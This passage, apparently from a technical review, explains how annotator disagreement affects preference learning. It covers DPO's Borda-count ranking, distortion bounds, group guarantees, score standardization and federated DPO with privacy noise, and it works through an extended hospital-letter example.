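In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another dataset of judgements about chatbot answers. Leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read a sample of these disagreements and noted the apparent causes, sometimes several for one pair.

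| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, especially for length, but their method can't establish it. If two answers differ mainly in length and the annotators choose at random, a researcher who reads the pair will still notice the difference in length and may attribute the disagreement to it. Only having the same annotators judge the same pairs again could show how many would stand by their choices.

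Some causes of disagreement are easy to remove. If a prompt has two reasonable readings, a developer can rewrite it rather than assume that the annotators have different values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the research, separates disagreement that comes from the text, the task design and the annotators, and notes that these sources interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently.

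Watching annotators work may also help explain why they disagree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing and found that they were more likely to reread the one they chose. But the paper still describes it as difficult to tell whether a disagreement reflects different opinions, low confidence or careless work.

### What a small team should collect

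Suppose the hospital can afford 1,000 judgements. If five doctors supply them and ρ is 0.05, the judgements are worth about 91 independent labels. Collecting 2,000 judgements from the same five doctors raises this only to 95, while spreading the original 1,000 over ten doctors raises it to 168. A team that wants to know what doctors in general prefer should therefore recruit more doctors before asking the same ones for more labels.

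It should also use part of the budget for overlap and repeats. One reasonable plan is to have 700 pairs judged once each and another 100 judged by two doctors, one of whom judges them twice. The repeat should come at least several days later, with the letters in the opposite order. If doctors disagreed with each other on 40% of pairs and with their own earlier judgments on 15%, this plan would estimate the average τ as 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.1. That is accurate enough to tell a panel with mostly random disagreement from one with lasting differences.

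The form should let doctors mark ties and, preferably, give a separate answer for pairs they can't compare. The formula for τ still works if the hospital counts two answers with opposite winners as one disagreement, and a winner and a tie as a quarter of a disagreement.

Every label needs a code identifying the annotator, the date, and the order of the two letters. Public datasets often lack the information this analysis requires. Jha could not use PRISM, because no two people judge the same answers, or the version of HelpSteer2 that gave only averaged scores. Codes also let researchers correct for individual scoring habits, and demographic information is a poor substitute. Of the six characteristics Raj checked, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a detectable link with how leniently people scored, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. But adding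 the code to the training data may not be enough for a model to learn individual differences. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a shared model made little use of the codes, and separate sets of parameters for each annotator captured their habits better.

The hospital should test the model on choices by doctors who supplied none of its training labels, as well as on new choices by those who did. With ten doctors, it can train a small reward model ten times, leaving out a different doctor each time, and compare the model's accuracy on that doctor's choices with its accuracy on new choices by the other nine. If accuracy is much lower for the doctors left out, the model has learned habits that other doctors don't share. The ten should come from different departments, because doctors on one ward may share a habit that none of these checks would detect.

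## What does direct preference optimization learn when annotators disagree?

Suppose repeated judgements show that the hospital's doctors have lasting disagreements about what makes a good letter, but the hospital still wants one model for everyone. DPO fits a single set of rewards to all the doctors' choices, assuming that those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Even if each doctor's choices do, the combined choices generally don't, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the mismatch.

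For one person, reward gaps add, so the odds of preferring A to C are the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. Averaging over people breaks this rule. That is why a single Bradley-Terry model predicted too many wins for A over C in the earlier example, where half the annotators saw a gap of 4 between A and B and again between B and C, and the other half had no preference.

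With only two answers, one reward gap can match any win rate, but that gap isn't the average of people's gaps. In the same example, the average gap between A and B is 2, which would give A 88% of the wins. A gets only 74%, so DPO fits a gap of about 1. People with strong preferences can't fully express them in a vote. Someone with a gap of 4 chooses A 98% of the time, only 10 points more often than someone with a gap of 2.

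### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

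The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum:

1. At the minimum, the rewards predict exactly as many wins for each answer as it actually had. If they predicted too few, raising that answer's reward would lower the loss.
2. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any opponent. If all answers face the same opponents equally often, a higher reward therefore means more predicted wins.
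3. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, ranking answers by reward is the same as ranking them by wins.

Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO, whose implicit rewards also rank answers by Borda count. The answer with the highest Borda count gets the largest proportional increase in probability over the reference model, though it may not become the most probable answer if the reference model gave it a very low probability. IPO's objective is based on Borda count too, so switching to it doesn't change what the model learns.

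Borda count ranks answers the same way as average benefit when everyone has the same preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this also holds, under mild conditions, if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others.

### Short, medium and long summaries

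Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

| Summary | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Benefit to C | Average benefit | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

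When people compare a medium summary with a short one, types A and C each choose medium 73% of the time and type B chooses it 5% of the time. The average is 50.3%, and it is the same for medium against long. DPO therefore ranks medium first, even though medium has the lowest average benefit. Type B loses three times as much from a medium summary as type A or C gains, but B's votes can't count for three times as much.

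The margin is tiny, which limits the loss. If the reference model writes all three lengths equally often and β is 0.1, DPO's model writes medium summaries 36% of the time and the other two 32% each. The model that best trades average benefit against the penalty would write medium summaries only 2% of the time. That model's average benefit is 1.33, compared with 1.21 for DPO's, so DPO loses about 9%.

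The ranking also depends on how consistently people choose. If every benefit in the table were half as large, choices would be closer to coin tosses, medium would win only 47.6% of its comparisons, and DPO would rank it last, as it should. If every benefit were twice as large, medium would win 58.8%. Inconsistent choices help here because we can infer from them how strongly people feel, whereas someone who always picks the better answer makes the same choice whether the gap is small or large.

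Favouring medium summaries is fairly harmless, but ignoring a minority's strong preferences can be serious. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer one answer (by half a unit), while the other 10% find it offensive and would lose 10.5 units. The offensive answer wins 56% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the model to leave the grants out, even though the students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

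Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real conflict between two standards rather than two groups of people. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%.

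Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The range is wide when the standards conflict, so a developer can judge each answer by the bottom of its range. Doing this with the better of two versions cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method avoids answers that some people would strongly reject, but it doesn't recover average benefit.

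### The choice of alternatives changes the ranking

An answer's Borda count depends on which alternatives it faces. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally common types of user and three answers:

| Answer | Benefit to type A | Benefit to type B | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Y has the highest average benefit and narrowly beats X, with 50.2% of the votes. But X beats Z 57.5% of the time, while Y beats Z 52.0% of the time. DPO ranks Y above X if Z makes up 2% of the answers in the dataset and X and Y share the rest equally, but it ranks X above Y if Z makes up 4%. Preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same mix of answers won't move Y back above X.

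To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each possible response, then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of alternatives. For 306 questions (20%), at least one mix ranked the responses differently than an even mix did, and for 136 the top choice changed. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough. The 20% is only a rough guide, because the values are estimates from a choice model and people answering a survey aren't judging chatbots.

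For the hospital, the mix depends on which drafts its model writes. If a new version of the model produces more long letters, DPO may rank the other letters differently, even if the doctors judge as before.

### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

A better loss function can't solve the problem if the comparisons are anonymous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose 10% of people prefer X to Y by 6 units and the other 90% prefer Y by 0.22. X wins half the comparisons, although it is better by 0.4 units on average. If we swap the two answers, Y is better by 0.4 units and the win rate is still 50%. The data are identical, so any method must give the same result in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum's argument about trade-offs between prompts has the same form, but the missing information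 in this example is how much the question matters to each person.

Knowing which labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. If people's reward gaps differ, averaging their choices pulls the win rate towards 50%. Shirali and colleagues estimate the size of this effect and include it in DPO's predicted probability:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(g) + (α/2) · σ''(g) · V

Here g is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and V is the variance of people's gaps. The second derivative of the logistic function, σ'', is negative when g is positive, so a larger V brings the prediction closer to 50%. The developer sets α, which is 0 in ordinary DPO and has a theoretical value of 1.

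To estimate V, they train a second model on pairs of labels from the same person. It predicts how likely one person is to make two given choices, such as choosing A over B both times. These predictions give the variance across people in the probability of choosing A, and dividing that variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives V. The two labels can concern different prompts, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice, but the second model then has to generalize to repeated judgements, which are absent from its training data.

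The formula is an approximation that works best when people's gaps are similar, which they aren't in the summary example. With α = 1, corrected DPO that starts from the reference model would still rank medium first, and α would have to exceed about 2.4 to change the order. The correction worked better in Shirali and colleagues' simulation with three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between the types. At α = 1, the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average benefit, and it did so more strongly at higher values of α.

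### Using only unanimous pairs

A developer who knows each annotator's type can estimate the average reward gap between two responses, A and B, across types. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each person's odds of choosing A over B are e raised to their reward for A minus their reward for B. The odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of these odds, which is e raised to the sum of the gaps. The developer can therefore estimate the sum from the unanimous pairs and divide it by the number of types to get the average.

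In the summary example, the three types unanimously prefer short to medium 6.9% of the time and medium to short 2.5% of the time. So short wins 73% of the unanimous verdicts, which corresponds to a total gap of 1 and an average of one third. This matches the true averages of 1.33 and 1. With m types, the loss for a unanimous pair is DPO's with one extra factor:

loss = −log σ( m · (β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B))) )

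Most of the labels go unused because the types disagree on 91% of these pairs. If the developer pays for 3,000 labels on 1,000 pairs, only about 94 pairs remain. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function of this general kind that finds the best model, given enough data, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

The method was tested by training Llama 3 8B on chatbot answers, with three simulated types of annotator that cared only about length. Using unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. But the simulated annotators voted on each pair repeatedly until they agreed, so these gains don't account for the extra labels.

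Training a separate reward model for each type of annotator avoids the trade-off. Each model learns from all of its type's labels, including those on which the types disagree. The developer averages the models' rewards, relabels the pairs using the averages, and then runs DPO. This requires more training and enough labels from each type, and the developer must first know or infer each annotator's type.

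### How much average benefit can a method lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate limits on how much average benefit a training method can lose. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that a person prefers an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 with probability σ(k), so a larger k means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest average benefit any one model could provide, divided by the average benefit of the model the method produces. They calculate it for the worst possible population, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose up to half of the possible benefit.

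If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If people choose the worst answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. Nash learning achieves this limit. It treats training as a game in which two models compete to produce the answers that people prefer. The goal is a model that no other model would beat more than half the time.

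| Method, with k = 4.6 | Free to leave the reference model | Kept close to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| DPO or a reward model | Between 2.34 and 4.69 | Can grow exponentially with k |

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered Gölz and colleagues' limit of about 5.5 to 4.69. So without a reference model, DPO's worst case is at most twice as bad as the best possible worst case.

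The reference model can make the result much worse. Suppose k is 10 and almost everyone values three answers at 0.1, 0 and 1, but one person in 5,000 values the second at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all the comparisons pair the first or second answer with the third, which nearly always wins. The second loses slightly less often than the first because a few people prefer it, so DPO ranks it higher. If the reference model almost never writes the third answer and the penalty keeps the trained model from writing it more often, the trained model will favor the second. The average benefit of that answer is 0.0002, which is 500 times lower than the first answer's 0.1.

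This example, adapted from one by Gölz and colleagues, depends on annotators mostly judging an answer that the model can hardly ever write. Developers often have the model write the answers they compare, which makes such an extreme mismatch unlikely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the reference model. They show that the distortion has no limit if annotators compare some pairs of answers much more often than others. They see this as a possible problem for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

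These bounds describe the worst case, so Nash learning won't always do better. In the summary example, medium beats both alternatives, so a model trained by Nash learning with no penalty would always write medium summaries, just as one trained by DPO would.

### One person's effect on the model

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) compares DPO and Nash learning as voting systems. It uses CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings. In each set, about 17 people ranked four answers. Under Nash learning with a weak penalty, moving an answer up in one person's ranking can make the model less likely to write it, which never happens under DPO. This happened in about 5% of the sets where changing one person's ranking made a noticeable difference.

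DPO has a different flaw. Adding a person who ranks an answer first can make the model less likely to write that answer. In one case, its probability fell from 87% to 27%. At β = 0.1, such reversals occurred in 14% to 20% of the sets where removing one person made a noticeable difference. They can happen because expected wins barely raise an answer's reward, while unexpected wins raise it a lot. If the new person's second choice had been losing to the other answers, its reward may rise more than the first choice's.

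The standard way of turning Borda counts into probabilities doesn't have this flaw, so Holliday and colleagues conclude that DPO is less like Borda voting than researchers often assume. DPO produces the same ranking as Borda only under certain conditions, such as everyone ranking all the answers. But the large reversals came from reference models that gave one answer nearly all the probability, and the effects were negligible when the reference model gave all four answers equal probability.

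### Guarantees for groups

A model can do well on average across the whole population and still do badly for one group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method with the best possible worst-case guarantee, 2.34 in the example above, for every group at once. It needs only one comparison per person, and the groups can overlap, as with young patients and diabetic patients. The total number of comparisons rises slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If the smallest group makes up 1% of users, the method needs about ten times as many comparisons as it would if that group made up 10%.

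The method can do this because it gives different answers to different groups, which requires knowing which groups a user belongs to. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended texts, and the simulation used the same model of how people choose that the theory assumes.

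In the summary example, the average benefit is 3 if each type of user gets its favourite length, 1.33 if everyone gets the best single length, and 1 if everyone gets DPO's first choice. Knowing a user's group is so valuable because most of the loss comes from giving everyone the same length, not from DPO's ranking.

### Would scores do better?

Scores record the strength of people's preferences, which must be known to average them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to minimize squared error in predicting each person's benefit learns the average benefit. If the three types of user reported their benefits as scores, the model would correctly rank short and long summaries above medium ones.

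This works only if a point means the same thing to everyone. Suppose type C tends to use the whole scale and scores the three lengths 0, 4 and 0 instead of 0, 1 and 0:

| Average score | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports their true benefit | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Type C uses the whole scale | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| True benefits, standardized for each person | −0.10 | 0.21 | −0.10 |

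Medium now comes first, as it does under DPO. Standardizing each person's scores, the usual correction when some people spread their scores more widely than others, also puts medium first, even when everyone reports their true benefit. Standardizing gives everyone's preferences the same overall strength. That is right if type C is a cautious scorer but wrong if type C cares less about length, and there is no way to tell which is true from the scores.

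Comparisons don't avoid this problem, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the gap between a person's scores for two responses from how consistently that person chooses one over the other. If two doctors care equally about short letters but one reads more carefully, that doctor will choose more consistently, and the model will infer larger gaps. Averaging these gaps gives careful people more influence, even when others have more at stake.

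Shirali and colleagues offer a reason to use some kind of average. Each person's rewards include an unknown added constant, which shouldn't affect the group's ranking. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards meets this requirement. A rule that maximizes the benefit of the worst-off person fails, because adding 10 to someone's rewards can change who is worst off. The proof doesn't determine the weights, and they call choosing them a social and policy question.

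A project can make the strength of annotators' preferences easier to compare by asking about shared consequences, such as asking doctors whether a mistake in a letter could delay treatment. This works better for safety than for taste, because doctors have no common measure of how much they dislike long letters.

### The case for Borda count

Borda count doesn't require measuring how strongly people feel, so an annotator can't gain influence by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good or bad. It hurts the students who need grants, but a model that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

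The summary example could also be an argument for Borda count. Short summaries are worth 4 to type B and nothing to the other two types, while medium summaries are worth 1 to everyone. A developer who has to give everyone the same length could reasonably choose medium, even though its average benefit is lower. But Borda count doesn't always favor such compromises, since it ranks the offensive answer first when 90% of users slightly prefer it.

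People can still manipulate the result by voting dishonestly. If types A and B always voted against medium summaries, even when they liked the alternative less, medium would fall to last place. If only type B did this, long summaries would come first, which is the worst result for type B.

A developer who wants to use Borda count should choose the alternatives so that each answer is compared with the same ones equally often. Holliday and colleagues describe a version of IPO that first calculates every answer's Borda score, then uses the differences between scores as training targets. This version suits datasets like CoVal, where many people rank the same few answers, but most preference datasets have only one comparison per pair.

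The hospital could reasonably let doctors vote on how long its letters should be, since a doctor who loses the vote gets only a slightly worse letter. It shouldn't let them vote on whether letters may omit a warning that only a few patients need. Most doctors might prefer the shorter version for their own patients, and their votes would count the same as those of the few whose patients could be harmed without the warning.

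## Can direct preference optimization be trained across users who keep their data?

The hospital could let its doctors vote on letter length because it held all their comparisons. Several hospitals that want to train one model together may not be able to pool theirs, because a doctor's choice between two letters can reveal something about a patient's health. Phone users' comparisons can also be private, since choosing between two answers about politics can reveal a user's opinions.

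In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) describe the legal obstacles to pooling preference data. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers preference data that hospitals collect during care. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, limits organisations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose and restricts its use for other purposes, such as training a model. Pooling can still be lawful, depending on consent, contracts and whether the hospital removes identifying details. Federated learning avoids pooling by leaving the comparisons where people made them.

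### One round of federated DPO

Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client takes E training steps on its own comparisons, using the ordinary DPO loss.
3. Each client sends back its new parameters, but not its comparisons.
4. The server averages the parameters, and the next round starts from the average.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client i has n_i of the n comparisons and ends the round with parameters θ_i, then:

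new θ = sum over clients of (n_i / n) · θ_i

All clients measure their log-ratios against the same frozen reference model. They usually train only a small set of added parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), because sending a whole 70-billion-parameter model takes about 280 gigabytes per client per round.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of this procedure in *OpenFedLLM*, a software framework for federated training of language models. They preferred DPO to RLHF partly because DPO is more stable, which matters when restarting a failed run involves many organisations. Their clients sent only 0.06% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights each round.

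They tested it with five clients, two of which took part in each round:

| Training data and test | Before training | One client alone | Federated DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, MT-Bench score | 4.05 | 4.35 | 4.52 |
| Assistant dialogues, MT-Bench score | 4.05 | 4.10 | 4.20 |
| Assistant dialogues, harmful requests refused | 15.6% | 31.4% | 39.0% |

Federated DPO with plain averaging beat training alone on every test. Ye and colleagues write that all their federated methods did so on UltraFeedback, but in their results, each of the three more elaborate methods did worse than training alone on at least one test. Each client had over 12,000 comparisons, and the UltraFeedback split was random, so the experiment doesn't cover clients with few labels or different preferences. It also didn't include a model trained on the pooled data, so it doesn't measure how much performance drops when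 the data is kept apart.

### Two clients who want opposite things

Suppose one hospital always prefers short letters and another always prefers long ones. The model starts out equally likely to write either. Let h be the log of its odds of writing a short letter rather than a long one, and treat h as the only parameter. With β and the step size both set to 1, each step at the short-letter hospital adds σ(−h) to h, and each step at the other subtracts σ(h):

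| | Short-letter hospital | Long-letter hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the server | 0 | 0 |
| After one local step | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| After two local steps | +0.88 | −0.88 |

If the hospitals have equally many comparisons, their updates average to 0, and the server sends back the model it started with. The same happens in every later round. The updates cancel even though the hospitals share a reference model, although Jiang and colleagues attribute this kind of cancelling to clients using different reference models and say it doesn't happen when they share one.

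If the short-letter hospital has 300 comparisons and the other has 100, the first average is 0.75 × 0.88 − 0.25 × 0.88, or 0.44. With one local step per round, the model settles at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of short letters, just as DPO would on the pooled data. With ten local steps per round, it settles at about 4.2 to 1.

The extra steps hurt the smaller hospital because its local copy soon comes to favour long letters. Its updates then become small, even though the shared model still favours short ones. Researchers call this client drift. The drift almost disappears if the steps are a tenth as large, since ten of them then lead to odds of about 3.0 to 1.

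### How close does training get?

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, gives a general bound on the error. Let F be the average of the clients' DPO losses. Its gradient measures how steeply F changes as the parameters change, and is zero where no small change would reduce the loss. If all N clients take part in each of R rounds, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the rounds, is at most:

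2(F₀ − F\*) / (ηER) + 2Lηζ² / N + 8L²η²Eκ²

The first term reflects how far the starting loss, F₀, is above the lowest possible loss, F\*. More rounds, more local steps or a larger step size, η, reduce this term.

The second term comes from noise in the gradient. Each step uses only a few comparisons, some of them mislabeled, so the gradient varies from step to step, with a variance of up to ζ². Averaging over N clients reduces this noise.

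The third term comes from differences between clients. κ² bounds the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the gradient of F. At the start of the two-hospital example, with equal amounts of data, the hospitals' gradients are −0.5 and +0.5, so the average squared distance is 0.25. L measures how quickly gradients change as the parameters move.

This example uses made-up values to show how the step size affects the bound. F₀ − F\* is 0.69, L, ζ² and κ² are all 1, and five clients take three local steps in each of 1,000 rounds.

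| Step size η | Distance from the optimum | Noise | Client differences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.066 |
| 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.052 |

Halving the step size cuts the bound's third term to a quarter but doubles the first, so smaller steps need more rounds. With a well-chosen step size, halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds.

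Phones are often offline, so a server may receive updates from only S of the N clients in a round. The noise term then becomes 8Lηζ²/S, the third term doubles, and there is a further noise term of 16L²η²E²ζ²/S. If a client starts from an old copy of the model, that adds another term, which grows with the number of rounds the copy is behind.

Jiang also analyses a decentralized variant with no server, where each client averages its model with its neighbours' models. In the bound for this variant, the terms for noise and client differences are larger when information spreads more slowly between clients. They are about four times as large for five clients in a line as for five clients all connected to each other.

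### Do smaller steps remove the effect of differences?

The third term of the bound contains η², so it shrinks as the step size η gets smaller. But the proof in the paper's appendix doesn't establish this. It first reaches a bound with the term 2κ², which doesn't depend on η, and then replaces that term with 8L²η²Eκ² "by choosing η small". For the bound to hold, the replacement must be at least as large as 2κ², but choosing a smaller η makes it smaller. Under the paper's own limit on the step size, 8L²η²Eκ² is at least 16 times smaller than 2κ².

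The claim still holds in at least one case. If every client takes one local step per round, the average of their steps is exactly one step on the pooled loss. Differences between clients then cause no error, so the 2κ² must come from a loose proof and not from federated training.

The paper also gives a lower bound, under which no algorithm can in general reduce the error below a multiple of Eκ²/S. Taken literally, this contradicts the upper bound, which approaches zero with small enough steps and enough rounds. In the argument behind the lower bound, half the clients pull the model towards +α and half towards −α, so a round that samples more clients from one half pushes the model off course. The squared error from this is about (ηEα)²/S, which also vanishes as the step size η shrinks. The lower bound therefore describes training with a fixed step size and does not conflict with the upper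 bound. A follow-up, *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), adds this condition when it calls the effect of differences between clients irreducible.

The same expression grows with E², while the third term of the upper bound grows only with E. E² is more plausible, because clients that take twice as many steps drift about twice as far apart. A developer who relies on the published formula could underestimate the harm from many local steps.

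### Experiments with five small clients

Jiang tested the theory on DistilGPT-2, a very small language model with 82 million parameters. Five clients each had 120 comparisons, either from Reddit, where upvotes decided which answer was better, or from Anthropic's assistant dialogues. The table shows the size of the gradient that remained after 80 rounds, so lower is better:

| Setting | Reddit answers | Assistant dialogues |
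|---|---|---|
| 1 local step per round | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 local steps | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 6 local steps | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 client per round | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 3 clients | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 5 clients | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Using more clients per round generally helped, as expected from the noise term. Stale models hurt training more than the theory suggests. On the assistant dialogues, training made almost no progress when clients' models could be two rounds out of date.

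The experiments hardly test the effect of client differences. Each client received a separate slice of the same dataset, and nothing in the procedure gave the clients different preferences. The step size was only 0.0001, so drift was negligible and extra local steps amounted to more training. Even with step sizes a hundred or a thousand times larger, six local steps ended with a smaller gradient than one.

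Training on the pooled data did worst, but this isn't evidence that federated DPO is better. The pooled run used four comparisons per step, while the five clients together used 20. Jiang measured gradients and training loss, not the quality of the model's answers or its accuracy on new comparisons.

### A model can converge and suit nobody

When the two hospitals have equal amounts of data, the gradient of their average loss is zero before training begins. The bound measures convergence by this gradient, so the model counts as already converged, even though it suits neither hospital. κ² affects only how closely training approaches a flat point of the average loss. A perfectly converged model still has all the problems of DPO on pooled data. For example, it ranks answers by Borda count, so a slight preference among many people can outweigh a strong preference among a few.

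Weighting clients by data size also distorts training. A phone user who supplies 300 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who supplies 30, whether or not the first user cares more. The server could weight every client equally, but then each of the second user's comparisons, including any mistaken ones, would count ten times as much as each of the first user's.

Ye and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model across four clients that specialised in general questions, mathematics, code and finance. The shared model had the best average rank, but the mathematics, code and finance clients each did better in their own field by training alone. In finance, for instance, the model trained alone scored 0.834 and the shared model 0.805. This experiment trained the models to follow instructions and used no comparisons, but a shared model has to compromise between preferences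 too. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) makes the same point about federated preference training in general.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which clients have conflicting preferences. Half of up to 100 clients hold only comparisons about helpfulness, and the other half hold only comparisons about harmlessness.

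The theory also assumes a simple softmax policy, which chooses each word using a weighted sum of fixed features. A real language model learns its features during training. Jiang expects the main conclusions to carry over to real models, but the exact constants don't. In a real model, a point where the loss is flat may also be far from the best point.

### Clients with a few dozen comparisons

Federated training could help most with the shortage of annotators, because users may contribute if they don't have to hand over their data. If 500 phone users make 20 comparisons each and ρ, the correlation between one person's labels, is 0.05, their 10,000 comparisons provide as much information as about 5,100 independent ones. The same number from five people would provide only as much as 99.

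But 20 comparisons per client are very few for local training. A client that takes ten steps with four comparisons per step goes through its data twice in each round. DPO doesn't limit how far a single label can move the model, so the model can quickly start to memorize the client's data. Averaging across clients dampens this, and taking fewer local steps would help too. The bounds cover only the training loss, so they don't show how well the model would generalize.

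*FedLLM-Bench* (2024) provides more realistic datasets, with between 38 and 747 clients each, including a set of preferences split by real user. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chatbot conversations grouped by user. Federated DPO with plain averaging raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 9.6% to 12.5%. This suggests that DPO can learn something from real users' separate data, but the gain is small and was measured on one test.

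Keeping each user's data on their phone also makes it harder to find out why users disagree. Each phone can have its user repeat a judgement and report only how often the answer changed. But to measure disagreement between users, the server must show several of them the same pair of responses, and it can do this only for prompts that aren't private.

### What an update can reveal

Keeping comparisons on a device doesn't keep them entirely secret. In the two-hospital example, the server can infer from an update of +0.88 that the hospital prefers short letters. Real updates contain millions of numbers and are harder to interpret, but they still depend on the private data. Ye and colleagues warn that the finished model may also memorize parts of that data.

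Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. It works poorly with two clients, because each can subtract its own update from the sum and recover the other's.

Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee by adding noise. In the version that Jiang and colleagues tested, each client shortens its gradient to a maximum length C and then adds random noise to every number in it, with this standard deviation:

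C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

A smaller ε means stricter privacy, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each number is about 4.8 times C. The test model trained only 4,096 numbers, yet the total noise is about 310 times as long as the longest gradient allowed. Averaging over five hospitals reduces this to about 139 times, and averaging over 10,000 phones reduces it to about three. Noise also averages out over many training steps, so learning is still possible, but strict privacy hinders learning far more with a small group of clients than with a large one.

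Jiang and colleagues suspect that noise harms DPO more than ordinary fine-tuning, because DPO's gradient is a difference between two quantities that may be similar. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it used 60 held-out comparisons and the results showed no clear trend as privacy became stricter.

### Malicious clients

A client can also lie, because the server can't see its data. The long-letter hospital could report 2,700 comparisons when it has 100, which would move the first average from +0.44 to −0.70 and make the model favour long letters. Capping each client's weight prevents this, but an attacker can still invent comparisons or join under many names.

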